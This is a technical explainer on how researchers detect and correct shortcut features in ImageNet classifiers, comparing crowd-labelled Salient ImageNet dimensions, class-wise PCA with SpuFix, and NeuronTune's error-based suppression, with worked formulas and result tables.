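E is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. H(E) is the uncertainty about E before the dimension's value is known, and H(E | v_j) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For purses, an error rate of 31% gives an initial uncertainty of about 0.89 bits. Knowing only whether the buckle dimension is above or below its threshold reduces this by about 0.04 bits. Even a dimension that Barlow selects may therefore be of little use for predicting whether a particular image will be misclassified, although the error rate is about twice as high on one side of the threshold as on the other.

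Singla and Feizi objected that a network may classify every image correctly by using a shortcut. E is then 0 for every image, so H(E) is 0 and the mutual information is 0 for every dimension, including the shortcut. The butterfly class "admiral" comes close to this case. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 99.85% of its training images correctly, with about two errors in 1,300. Barlow would have almost no errors to analyse, but one of the five dimensions with the highest importance for this class was a shortcut.

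Barlow's own results fit the objection. Singla and colleagues checked how often the tree's most important branch contained more than 20% of a group's errors and had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the group's average. When they grouped images by true class and used a single threshold, the branch met both criteria for 60% of classes in an ordinary ResNet-50 and 98% in the robust one. When they grouped images by predicted class, the figures were 21% and 79%. The robust network is less accurate and so provides more errors to explain, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the dimensions also come from that network and may describe its errors better.

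The importance score does not test whether the absence of a pattern leads to errors, but Barlow can detect this, as with purses without buckles. Singla and colleagues call the buckle an overemphasised feature, meaning a part of the object that the network depends on too much.

The two methods can also give similar results. One of the machine-learning practitioners who tried Barlow noticed that a dimension for "seat belt" seemed to respond to hair, and "seat belt" is one of the three classes for which Singla and Feizi's workers found only shortcuts.

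### Extending the search to all of ImageNet

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) repeated the crowd study for the remaining 768 classes. About 12% of the new dimensions were shortcuts, a slightly smaller share than in the first study. The complete dataset has 5,000 combinations of class and dimension, of which 630 are shortcuts, spread over 357 classes. The share of classes with at least one shortcut fell only from 40% to 36%, so the unusual selection of the first 232 classes had not biased the first estimate much.

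The new study also tested whether the patterns held over a wider range of images. For each combination, workers compared heatmaps for 15 images taken from the 260 with the highest activations, which make up about 20% of the class. The pattern was consistent for 96% of object features but only 87% of shortcuts, probably because most pictures of a bee show parts of the bee, while many of those further down the ranking may lack the shortcut and contain something else. The 87% is not directly comparable with the earlier 95%, since the workers saw more images and also had to check the heatmaps individually.

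Most of the published masks fall outside the range that workers checked. Salient ImageNet's project page, *Instance-wise soft segmentation masks for core and spurious features of all classes*, lists 6,405,835 masks, exactly five for every ImageNet training image. The top 260 images for each combination that passed the test account for about 1.2 million masks, or 19% of the total.

For 15 classes, including "ski", "snorkel", "volleyball", "balance beam" and "puck", all five dimensions were shortcuts. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, in *Hard ImageNet*, investigated what these classes have in common. They had to collect outlines of the objects by hand because none of the five dimensions could be used to make object masks. The objects were smaller and further from the centre than those in a comparison set of 20 more typical classes. Cropping the image to a square, a standard step before classification,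 sometimes removed the object entirely. Howler monkeys and baseball players are exceptions, as they are larger and more central. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that dense foliage and the colours of a baseball field are very easy to recognise. The network may still have a dimension for the object in any of these 15 classes, because one could rank sixth or lower.

### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that hurt

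Singla, Moayeri and Feizi also examined whether the shortcut dimensions caused the robust network's errors. For each class, they compared the images that the network correctly assigned to the class with those it wrongly assigned to it. They calculated the average activation of the class's shortcut dimensions and of its object dimensions in each set of images. They could do this for 324 classes that had at least one dimension of each kind.

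In 84 classes, the shortcut dimensions were more active and the object dimensions less active on images wrongly assigned to the class. This suggests that shortcuts led the network to misclassify these images. In one example, the network classified a fireboat as an airship, apparently because something in the image looked like a cloudy sky.

In 17 classes, the pattern was reversed. The object dimensions were more active on the wrongly assigned images, while the shortcut dimensions were more active on the correct ones and so helped to distinguish them. In a related example, most of a matchstick lay outside the frame of the photograph. The object dimensions responded weakly, but the flame activated a shortcut dimension strongly enough for the network to recognise the matchstick.

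In the remaining 223 classes, both kinds of dimension changed in the same direction, so the comparison does not separate their effects. It also covers only images that the network assigned to the class. An image of a matchstick that the network missed because there was no flame is in neither set, so the comparison may understate the harm. Still, it shows that switching off every shortcut dimension could make some correct predictions wrong, and Singla, Moayeri and Feizi advise against removing these dimensions without checking each class.

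### Training with the masks

The same concern shaped core risk minimization, the training method after which the paper is named. The method adds random noise outside the object, so the network has to predict the class mainly from the object itself:

x* = x + z · (1 − c)

Here x is the image, z is random noise, and c is the object mask, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, with intermediate values where the mask is uncertain. If an image has no mask, c is 1 everywhere and the method reduces to ordinary training, in which the network can still use a flame to recognise a matchstick.

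The researchers added the noise to only some of the training batches, because networks otherwise adapted to the noise and became less accurate on normal images. They also penalised the network if small changes outside the object would greatly affect its error. The table gives the average accuracy over four training runs of a ResNet-50.

| Training | Normal images | Noise outside the object | Noise on the object |
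|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| With noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| With penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| With both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

The combination raised accuracy with noise outside the object by 12 percentage points. Some improvement was expected, because the training and the test used the same kind of noise. But accuracy with noise on the object fell, when it should have risen if the network had merely become better at coping with noise. The masks therefore seem good enough to direct a network's attention towards the object. However, the masks for both training and testing came from the same robust network, so neither would reveal a shortcut that this network had wrongly marked as part of the object.

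### Where the object ends

One dimension, which probably responds to mountains, is a shortcut for "Alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski", but an object feature for "valley" and "volcano". A list of shortcut dimensions therefore makes sense only with the classes they apply to.

Some boundaries are less obvious. The other keys on a keyboard are not part of the space bar, but they would be part of the object if the class were "keyboard". The workers' instructions settled several such cases in advance, stating for instance that legs are not part of a maillot (a dancer's or swimmer's tight garment) and that a baby is not part of a bassinet. Other researchers could reasonably choose different boundaries in some cases and so find a different number of shortcuts in the same embedding.

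A verdict also doesn't show how much damage a shortcut does. Salient ImageNet includes any shortcut, whereas *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) covers only those that can make a network predict the class when the object is absent. This stricter test found 322 shortcuts in 233 classes, compared with Salient ImageNet's 630 in 357. The two counts come from different networks and selections, so the gap doesn't measure how many of the 630 are harmless.

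### Shortcuts outside the top five

Singla and Feizi's first study already suggested that five dimensions per class were too few. Shortcuts appeared at all five ranks, at least 19 times at each, and were more common at ranks four and five than at the top, so there is no reason to expect them to stop after rank five.

Neuhaus and colleagues selected 100 classes for which they had found a harmful shortcut, and Salient ImageNet reported no shortcut at all for 46 of them. The missed shortcuts include feeders for hummingbirds, eucalyptus leaves for koalas and graffiti for freight cars. The crowd workers' instructions had used graffiti on a freight car as an example of a shortcut, so the workers knew to look for it, but they did not recognise it in any of the dimensions that the ranking selected. Neuhaus and colleagues chose the classes from their own findings, so the 46% is not an estimate of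 how often Salient ImageNet misses a shortcut.

Averaging helps to explain such omissions. A hummingbird feeder is visible in about 15% of the class's training images. Suppose a dimension has a weight of 1 and an activation of 3 in those images and 0 in all others. Its importance is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45. A dimension for the bird's bill that contributes 0.6 to every image ranks higher, although the feeder dimension adds five times as much to the score whenever a feeder appears. A shortcut found in a small part of the training data can therefore rank low even when it is decisive for those images. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the top five dimensions stay the same if the average covers the images that belong to the class instead of those assigned to it, so the choice of images is not the cause.

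### Different dimensions with the same images

Several of a class's top dimensions often show the same thing, which would limit the benefit of inspecting more of them. Neuhaus and colleagues compared the five most activating images for each of a class's top five dimensions and counted how often two dimensions shared an image, out of a possible 50. The counts were highest for "badger", "king snake" and "groom", at between 24 and 28. Three of the badger dimensions had exactly the same five images.

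For king snakes, all five dimensions showed nearly the same pattern, and the workers labelled them all as object features. Neuhaus and colleagues analysed the same embedding with principal components, which combine many dimensions, and found that one of the top five components responded to hands.

For grooms, four of the five dimensions had similar images and heatmaps, but the workers labelled three as shortcuts and one as an object feature. Three of these four labels were decided by three votes to two, so one different vote would have reversed each. Dimensions with the same top images may still respond differently to other pictures, but the workers could not see this. The total of 630 therefore counts some shortcuts more than once, and a few of its labels depend on which five people voted.

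## Principal components computed for each class

Neuhaus and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA) to avoid inspecting several dimensions that show the same photographs. PCA is a standard method that replaces the original dimensions with combinations of them. They run it separately for each class and call this class-wise neural PCA. Each component describes one way the photographs of a class differ, such as whether the hummingbird is at a feeder.

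### Why change the axes

An embedding of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space with 2,048 axes, one per dimension. A researcher can also describe that point by its coordinates on a different set of axes. Each new coordinate is a weighted combination of the old ones. If there are as many new axes as old ones, all at right angles, the change loses no information.

Researchers usually do this because a single dimension may mix unrelated patterns, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) note in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that reading one concept from each dimension assumes that the network has no more concepts than dimensions. Older findings are mixed. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) cites one study in which random directions, like single dimensions, had recognisable meanings, and another in which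 rotating the axes made them harder to interpret. The original axes therefore seem better than arbitrary ones, but well-chosen axes could be better still.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested several ways of choosing directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50. They scored each direction with an automated measure of how visually similar its five most activating images were. Directions from k-means, a method that groups similar activations, scored higher than single neurons and principal components. In untrained networks, too, k-means directions scored higher than neurons, so a direction can have a clear meaning without being learned. These results give no reason to expect especially clear pictures from PCA, though they may not carry over to embeddings, because the automated measure agreed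 less well with people's judgments in later layers.

PCA has a different advantage in a search for shortcuts, because it detects variation instead of high averages. In the earlier hummingbird example, the bill dimension outranked the feeder dimension. But the bill contributed equally to every photograph, so its variance is 0, while the feeder, which added 3 points in 15% of them, has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 × 3², or about 1.15. PCA therefore finds the feeder first. However, PCA would miss a shortcut that added 3 points to every photograph of the class, because its variance would be 0, even though it would top the ranking by average contribution.

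### From class contributions to components

For one class, the calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply each activation by its weight for the class. This turns the embedding into a list of class contributions, z = (v₁w₁, …, v_M w_M).
2. Average these lists over all training images of the class, and subtract the average z̄ from each list.
3. Calculate the covariance matrix C, which records which contributions rise and fall together.
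4. Calculate the eigenvectors u₁, …, u_M of C. The first is the direction in which the images vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

C = Σ (z − z̄)(z − z̄)ᵀ

The sum runs over the training images of the class. The weighting in step 1 matters because an embedding can vary a great deal in ways that hardly affect the class score. It also gives each class its own components, even though all classes share one embedding.

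The class score is the sum of the entries of z plus a constant. To divide it among the components, Neuhaus and colleagues define the contribution of component l as

α_l = (sum of the entries of u_l) × (u_l · (z − z̄))

The second factor is the image's coordinate on the new axis. The first converts this coordinate into points of the class score. All the contributions together give the score exactly:

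score = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_M + (sum of the entries of z̄) + constant

The last two terms are the same for every image, so the components account for everything that makes one image score higher than another.

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, and for one image the centred list z − z̄ is (1.0, 0.5). This image scores 1.5 points above its class average. Let the eigenvectors be (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

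- The coordinate on the first component is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. The entries of the eigenvector add up to 1.4, so the contribution is 1.4 × 1.0 = 1.4.
- The coordinate on the second component is 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The entries add up to 0.2, so the contribution is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

The contributions add up to 1.5, as they should. The second coordinate is half as large as the first, but its contribution is only a fourteenth as large, because the entries of its eigenvector nearly cancel out. A component can therefore vary greatly from image to image and still have little effect on the score.

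Contributions are measured from the class average, so they can also be negative. Augustin and colleagues point out that the low end of a component can correspond to a different feature, not just to the absence of the pattern at the high end.

### A picture that starts from grey

To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues look at the training images with the highest contributions and also generate a new image. They start from a uniform grey and change it in 200 steps so that the contribution rises:

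maximise α_l(x) while ‖x − grey‖ ≤ 30

Singla and Feizi's feature attack is similar but starts from a photograph that already activates the dimension, so the result often looks much like that photograph. A grey image contains nothing to amplify, so whatever appears in it comes from the network. The limit of 30 keeps the changes small, which helps avoid the exaggerated patterns that stronger optimisation tends to produce.

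Like the feature attack, the method needs an adversarially robust network, in this case a ResNet-50 trained to withstand several kinds of small change. For the second component of "hummingbird", the generated image shows a feeder and no bird. Neuhaus and colleagues report a contribution of 9.7 for this image, compared with a maximum of 7.5 among the training photographs. The network assigned the image a probability of 1.00 of showing a hummingbird.

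### From 128 components to ten

The variance falls quickly from one component to the next, so Neuhaus and colleagues generated images for only the first 128 components. They kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class.

This second step narrows the search to damaging shortcuts. The optimisation directly targets only one component's contribution, not the network's confidence. If the resulting image shows a feeder without a bird and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder is probably enough to trigger the prediction. A shortcut that raises the score only slightly is likely to be filtered out at this step.

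A machine-learning researcher then looked at the ten components of each class. For each one, the screen showed the generated image, the five training images with the highest contributions, and heatmaps for all six. The researcher marked a component as a shortcut if it met three criteria:

1. The generated image mainly shows something that is not part of the class.
2. The five training images consistently show the same thing.
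3. The heatmaps lie mainly outside the class object.

A class took about 45 seconds on average, or 4.5 seconds per component, and all of ImageNet took about 13 hours. Collecting five votes on each of Salient ImageNet's 5,000 combinations would take more than 300 hours at the pace of Singla and Feizi's crowd workers.

The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked these and rejected 15, which left 322 components in 233 classes, or about 3% of the 10,000 inspected. The second person saw only the marked components, so this check could remove false alarms but not recover components the researcher had missed.

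### Two types of harmful shortcut

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish correlated, spurious and harmful features. A feature is correlated with a class if it often appears with the object but also occurs without it, as feeders do. It is spurious if the network has learned to use it as evidence for the class. This is not necessarily a problem, and people use context too. The feature is harmful if it is enough to make the network predict the class when the object is absent.

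Shortcuts can do harm in two ways. In the first, called spurious class extension, the network also predicts the class for pictures that show only the shortcut, such as labelling a feeder without birds "hummingbird". Test accuracy may not fall, because the test set contains hardly any such pictures, so the problem may go unnoticed until someone uses the network on other photographs.

A spurious shared feature appears in two classes but more often in one of them. For example, fireboats and fountains both produce jets of water, but ImageNet has more training images of jets with fireboats than with fountains. The network therefore associates the jet with "fireboat" and misclassifies many fountains. Because fountains are a class in the dataset, an ordinary test can reveal these errors.

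One feature, such as a hummingbird feeder, can do both. The feeder has parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear in photographs of bees. When bees sit on a feeder, the network predicts "hummingbird", even though the bees are in plain view and "bee" is one of its classes. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) uses the same two types, but aims to generate pictures of the shortcuts instead of searching for photographs.

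A generated image is only indirect evidence of harm, so Neuhaus and colleagues also looked for real photographs. They sorted the nine million pictures of the OpenImages collection by a component's contribution and checked the first 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept a picture if it did not show the object and three ordinary networks also assigned it to the class. The number kept ranged from 77 for "hummingbird" to 179 for "freight car". The table gives their published values for ten photographs per class.

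| Predicted class | What the photographs show | Component's contribution | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | feeder | 2.9–5.9 | 0.78–0.94 |
| Freight car | graffiti | 2.2–4.0 | 0.79–0.97 |
| Koala | eucalyptus or other plants | 2.2–3.5 | 0.36–0.74 |
| Fireboat | water jet | 1.8–2.3 | 0.53–0.84 |

For comparison, the feeder component contributed between −1.0 and 2.2 in five randomly chosen training images of hummingbirds. Among five random training images of fireboats, two had confidences of only 0.12 and 0.02, lower than any of the ten photographs with a jet and no boat. Neuhaus and colleagues selected photographs on which the networks fail, so these examples show that the failure happens, but not how often.

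The search also showed that "feeder" is too narrow a name for the hummingbird component, since many of the retrieved photographs showed red flowers, which also appear in the generated image. This component, the second, captures the images in which a feeder is clearly visible, but a further 15% of the class's training images show part of a feeder and belong to the third component. PCA separates patterns of variation, which need not match the things people have words for.

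Augustin and colleagues tested the harm more directly with their image generator. They edited pictures of other classes to raise a component that Neuhaus and colleagues had marked as harmful. Raising the first component of "great white shark" changed the surface of the water in pictures of a fireboat and an alligator. The network then predicted "great white shark" for both, although the boat and the alligator were still visible and nothing resembling a shark had appeared. This is stronger evidence than the photographs from OpenImages, because the original picture serves as a control.

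Neuhaus and colleagues had run a similar experiment, adding graffiti to pictures to make the network predict "freight car". But their procedure also changed the pictures to directly raise the network's confidence in the target class, so the component was not the only thing guiding the changes.

### SpuFix

Since the score is a sum, removing a component's influence takes only a subtraction. Neuhaus and colleagues call this correction SpuFix:

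corrected score = score − Σ max(α_l, 0)

The sum runs over all components of the class that a person has marked as shortcuts. SpuFix subtracts positive contributions and keeps negative ones, because the low end of a component may represent something else. If the first component in the two-dimensional example were a shortcut, the image's score would fall by 1.4 points, to 0.1 above the class average. The method doesn't change the embedding and needs no retraining or further labels.

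The effect on one picture can be large, because each extra point in the score multiplies the odds of the class by about 2.7. In one of the feeder photographs, the contribution was 5.7 and the confidence was 0.94. If everything else stayed the same, removing the contribution would reduce the confidence to about 0.05.

Neuhaus and colleagues measured the effect more broadly with Spurious ImageNet, their collection of 75 photographs for each of 100 harmful shortcuts. For each class they calculated an AUC, which here is the probability that the network is more confident in the class for a test photograph of the object than for a photograph of the shortcut alone. A network that ignored the shortcut should reach 1. The correction raised the robust ResNet-50's average AUC over the 100 classes from 0.630 to 0.763.

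According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the AUC rose for 95 of the 100 classes, and by at least 0.1 for 49 of them. The largest gains were for "bookshop" (0.332 to 0.932), "flagpole" (0.279 to 0.819) and "Band Aid" (0.246 to 0.778). All three started well below 0.5. For example, the network had usually assigned higher confidence for "flagpole" to an image of a flag without a pole than to a photograph of a flagpole.

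These figures partly reflect how the test photographs were chosen, because the same component contributions were used to select the photographs and to correct the scores. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected 30 more photographs without using any network, ten each of feeders, US flags, and buildings by canals, which are a shortcut for "gondola". The original network assigned 21 of the 30 to the shortcut's class, and the corrected one assigned 7. Average confidence in these classes fell from 0.57–0.70 to 0.05–0.13. The sample is small, but the results suggest that most of the improvement is real.

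The new predictions were often no more sensible than the old ones. Without "flagpole", the network classified several flags as parachutes, and it classified one feeder as red wine and another as a lipstick. Neither flags nor feeders are among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so no correct class was available.

SpuFix also lowered the robust network's accuracy on ordinary test images from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues regard this as mostly a good sign, because several of the new errors come from classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", where cropping often removes the object and only the shortcut could have given the right answer. It is still a small loss for someone who only wants the most accurate labels for similar photographs.

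Finding a shortcut does not guarantee that subtracting its component will help. For "dam", the first component responds to waterfalls, and the network classified pictures of waterfalls without a dam as "dam" with up to 99% confidence. But in the examples that Neuhaus and colleagues published, this component added only about 0.1 points to the score, so removing it would lower the odds of "dam" by about 10%. The component has the greatest variance yet contributes little, so the entries of its eigenvector probably almost cancel out, as in the second component of the two-dimensional example. Waterfalls are a shortcut, as the component's pictures show, but most of their influence on the score must come through other components.

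### Components and single dimensions compared

Salient ImageNet missed the leaves around koalas, but Neuhaus and colleagues found them in the third component, in both the generated image and the heatmaps. They also found twigs for the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, and forest for the mountain bike. However, Salient ImageNet's dimensions and these components came from different robust networks, which may explain part of the difference.

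A fairer comparison uses Singla and Feizi's network for both methods. Neuhaus and colleagues computed its top five components for each of the 1,000 classes and compared them with the top five dimensions. For hummingbirds, only the components included the feeder. For grooms, the top dimensions had mostly shown the same photographs, but three of the components each responded to a different shortcut, namely the bride, ceilings with lights, and trees or bushes.

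The table applies the earlier count of shared images (out of 50) to components and lists the three worst classes for each method.

| Class | Shared images, dimensions | Shared images, components |
|---|---|---|
| Badger | 28 | 0 |
| King snake | 24 | 1 |
| Groom | 24 | 1 |
| Lumbermill | 0 | 10 |
| Barbershop | 6 | 8 |
| English foxhound | 1 | 5 |

Components repeat each other much less, even in the worst cases. Three measures of visual similarity gave the same result over all 1,000 classes, although Neuhaus and colleagues warn that these measures were designed to recognise near-copies and may be uninformative for very different pictures.

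Orthogonal components can still be repetitive, because one photograph can have high values on several of them. For the lumbermill, two pairs of components show tree trunks and planks, but none of the top five dimensions responds to this shortcut. For the English foxhound, two components show a white fence, while the heatmap for the dimensions lies mainly on the dog. A varied set of components is therefore useful for finding shortcuts, but the number of shared images does not measure how many shortcuts a method finds.

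Neuhaus and colleagues themselves judged the components in this comparison, while the labels for the dimensions came from crowd workers who voted without knowing about any rival method. Counting the shortcuts that the same people find with each method, in the same network and without knowing which method produced the pictures, would show how much the change of axes helps.

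## Selecting dimensions by the model's mistakes

Rankings by average contribution or by principal component only shorten the list of candidates, and a person still has to look at pictures to decide which are shortcuts. NeuronTune uses the network's own mistakes to make that decision. It selects dimensions that are more active when the network is wrong about a class than when it is right, switches them off, and refits the last layer on the others. Barlow had already related dimensions to errors, but it produced a report for people to read rather than correcting the network.

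### The score and the correction

Zheng and colleagues start from a trained network and a set of images with class labels, normally the validation set, which played no part in training. They do not need to know which images contain a shortcut. The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the images of each class into those the network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies.
2. Calculate every dimension's median activation in both sets, and subtract one median from the other to get a score.
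3. Mark a dimension as biased if its score is above zero for at least one class.
4. Set the activations of all biased dimensions to zero, for every image and every class.
5. Refit the last layer on the training images, using equal numbers from each class, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

score of dimension i for class y = median of v_i on misclassified images − median of v_i on correct images

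Suppose one dimension has a median activation of 1.1 on misclassified waterbirds and 0.3 on correctly classified ones. Its score is 0.8, so it is biased. A second dimension, with medians of 0.5 and 1.5 respectively, scores −1.0. It is unbiased for this class because high activations occur with correct predictions.

Zheng and colleagues expect most dimensions to mix object and shortcut features, and consider it too difficult to sort them into two kinds. Their score measures only whether a dimension's high values accompany errors, so neither label describes what the dimension represents.

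They illustrate this with their artificial dataset of object, shortcut and noise numbers. The trained classifier reached 95.4% average accuracy on the training data but 66.2% in the worst group. For the class labelled −1, the shortcut number is usually near 0 and occasionally near 1, and the classifier tends to fail on the examples where it is near 1. The shortcut dimension therefore had a positive score, and suppressing it together with the noise dimension raised worst-group accuracy on both training and test data.

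The same example shows why Zheng and colleagues take the absolute value of every activation before scoring. In this class, the object dimension's activation is usually near −1 and tends to be higher in misclassified examples. Without absolute values, the score could mark the object dimension as biased.

Retraining changes which images the network gets wrong, so NeuronTune alternates between scoring dimensions and retraining, for 40 rounds on the two main image datasets. To choose among the retrained versions without group labels, Zheng and colleagues add up the absolute scores of all dimensions over all classes. They call this sum the spuriousness fitness score (SFit) and prefer versions with a high value, in which biased and unbiased dimensions are easy to tell apart.

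The embedding stays fixed during retraining, so SFit can change only because the set of misclassified images changes. A version with very few errors may get a high SFit because medians of a few images are noisy. The choice of criterion made little difference in practice. When Zheng and colleagues selected versions by the accuracy of the worst class instead, worst-group accuracy was 91.8% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA, compared with 92.2% and 83.1% using SFit.

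### What the selected dimensions respond to

For each class in the two datasets, Zheng and colleagues visualised the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring dimensions. They showed each dimension's activations on correctly classified and misclassified images, along with photographs that activated it strongly.

| Class | Lowest scores ("unbiased") | Highest scores ("biased") |
|---|---|---|
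| Landbird | parts of birds, land | water |
| Waterbird | parts of birds, water | land |
| Non-blond | men and women | only women |
| Blond | lighter hair or backgrounds | faces, slightly darker hair or backgrounds |

For waterbirds, the "unbiased" dimensions include those that represent water, the best-known shortcut in the field. The network classifies waterbirds on water correctly but misclassifies many of those on land, so water is associated with correct predictions and land with errors. If NeuronTune used only the scores for waterbirds, it would remove the land dimensions and keep the water ones.

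Pooling the scores over both classes solves this problem. The landbirds that the network misclassifies are mostly on water, so a dimension for water has a positive score for landbirds. NeuronTune removes dimensions that are biased for either class, so it removes the dimensions for both backgrounds.

Zheng and colleagues justify the pooling by arguing that, in a well-defined task, a dimension biased for one class cannot be essential to another. Their example uses the classes "rectangle" and "blue". A dimension for blue would be biased for "rectangle" and essential to "blue", but only because a blue rectangle belongs to both classes.

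The argument does not account for classes that look alike. Suppose a dimension responds to webbed feet, and the network misclassifies some landbirds as waterbirds because their feet look webbed in the photograph. The dimension is then more active on misclassified landbirds than on correctly classified ones, and NeuronTune removes it, although webbed feet are part of what makes a bird a waterbird. With only two classes, every misclassified landbird has strong evidence for "waterbird" in its image, and the score cannot distinguish whether that evidence is in the background or in the bird. The score works on Waterbirds because most of the errors there come from the background.

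The results for blond people may include such a case, because some of the biased dimensions respond to images with slightly darker hair, which is legitimate evidence that a person is not blond. Zheng and colleagues emphasise the heatmaps, which mostly cover the face, but a heatmap of a face cannot show whether a dimension encodes gender.

The zero threshold is also very permissive. A dimension unrelated to the errors has a positive score about half the time by chance. If its scores were independent across classes, it would have a positive score for at least one class 75% of the time with two classes and 99.8% of the time with nine. The visualised dimensions come from the two ends of the ranking, so they give little information about the many dimensions with scores just above zero, which NeuronTune also removes.

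### Testing the theory

Zheng and colleagues support the score with theorems about a simplified linear model. Each picture has an object part x_o and a shortcut part x_s, and the label y is a number:

y = β · x_o + ε_o

x_s = s γ y + ε_s

Here β and γ are fixed unit vectors, and ε_o and ε_s are noise. The sign s is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, so the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction p of the images. The noise in the object part has a much larger variance (η_o²) than the noise in the shortcut part (η_s²), which makes the shortcut easier to use for predicting the label.

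Ordinary training gives the shortcut part a weight of z* and the object part a weight of 1 − z*, where

z* = (2p − 1) η_o² / (η_o² + η_s²)

If p is 0.95 and η_o² is nine times η_s², then z* is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. When the shortcut agrees with the label, the output is about 0.19y + 0.81y = y. When it disagrees, the output is 0.19y − 0.81y = −0.62y, which has the wrong sign, so the model predicts the wrong class.

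Each dimension of the embedding is a weighted sum of the two parts. Let g_i be how strongly dimension i responds to the shortcut part. Zheng and colleagues make three claims:

- The dimensions to suppress are those with a negative g_i.
- The score is approximately −2μg_i, where the two classes have the labels μ and −μ, so a positive score identifies these dimensions.
- Suppressing them and refitting the last layer brings the model closer to an unbiased one, provided that every dimension responds about equally to the object and the shortcut.

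The criterion depends on an arbitrary choice of sign. Suppose the dimension with medians of 1.1 and 0.3 has a last-layer weight of 2. Negating both the weight and all of the dimension's activations leaves every class score and prediction unchanged, because the dimension affects them only through the product of g_i and the weight. But the medians become −1.1 and −0.3, so the dimension's score changes from 0.8 to −0.8, and the criterion classifies it as unbiased instead of biased.

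Zheng and colleagues derive the value −2μg_i for the class labelled μ, but the same steps give +2μg_i for the other class. Pooling over both classes would therefore remove every dimension that responds to the shortcut, while the proof of the third claim requires some of them to remain.

Taking absolute values avoids both difficulties, but the theorem does not cover that version of the score. In the linear model, a dimension that responds only to the shortcut takes values around μg_i and −μg_i. Their absolute values are equal, so the score would be about zero and miss that dimension. These problems affect the proof more than the image experiments. Activations in a ResNet-50 embedding are never negative, so taking absolute values changes nothing, and nobody could flip a dimension's sign without changing the architecture.

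Even if the third claim holds, the improvement it describes is small. According to the proof, refitting the layer changes the weight of the object part from 1 − z* to z* but leaves the weight of the shortcut part the same. In the example, the object part's weight rises from 0.19 to 0.81, and the output for a picture with a misleading shortcut goes from −0.62y to 0, so the model would be undecided about the picture instead of wrong. An unbiased model gives the shortcut part a weight of zero. In Zheng and colleagues' formula, this happens when p is 0.5, which means refitting the last layer on data in which the shortcut is right only half the time.

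The proofs also rely on incompatible values of z*. The proof of the third claim assumes that z* is near 1, which makes the new object weight nearly ideal. The second claim depends on a lemma that most misclassified pictures have a misleading shortcut, and the argument for this lemma relies on z* approaching 0. But the lemma assumes that p is above 0.75 and that η_o² is much larger than η_s², which puts z* at about 0.5 or higher. The lemma's conclusion could still hold for a network that is almost always right when the shortcut agrees, but this would have to be checked for each network.

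The condition attached to the third claim causes another conflict. If every dimension responds equally to the object and the shortcut, the total weights of the two parts must also be equal. Ordinary training makes these totals 1 − z* and z*, so z* would have to be about 0.5. The object weight would then be 0.5 before and after NeuronTune, and the promised improvement would disappear. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect the method to work, so the case for it depends on the experiments.

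### Results and ablations

Zheng and colleagues tested NeuronTune with different data for scoring and retraining, and also without suppressing any dimensions. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50.

| Images for scoring | Images for retraining | Suppression | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | original network | no | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| – | training set | no | 82.7% | 53.9% |
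| training set | training set | yes | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| validation set | training set | yes | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| half of validation set | other half | yes | 92.5% | 87.3% |

On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer with balanced classes raises accuracy by 10 points without any suppression, and suppression adds another 9.5 points. Suppression adds 29 points on CelebA, so it is the more important step there.

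The gains came with lower average accuracy, which fell from 97.3% to 94.4% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 92.0% on CelebA. With half of the validation set used for retraining, NeuronTune matched last-layer retraining with group labels, which reached 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA.

The choice of images for scoring matters a great deal. When dimensions were scored on the training set, suppression gave a worse result on Waterbirds than retraining alone. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A network that has memorised its training images makes few errors on them, and those errors are little help in finding shortcuts.

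The Waterbirds validation set is also balanced by background within each class, unlike the training set. It contains 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. NeuronTune does not use background labels, but it benefits from images chosen with the backgrounds in mind. A random sample of the training distribution would produce far fewer informative errors.

CelebA is a fairer test in this respect, because only 182 of the 3,056 blond people in its validation set are men, about the same share as in training. But the lemma about misclassified pictures can easily fail here. If the network misclassifies 53% of the blond men, as it does in the test set, that makes about 96 errors. There are 2,874 blond women, so an error rate above 3.3% among them would make women the majority of the misclassified blond people. The median would then mainly describe women whom the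 network misclassified for some other reason.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether weakening the biased dimensions would be enough. On CelebA, they multiplied those dimensions' activations by a factor between 0 and 1, then refitted the last layer on half of the validation set.

| Factor | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 87.3% | 71.5% | 72.2% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
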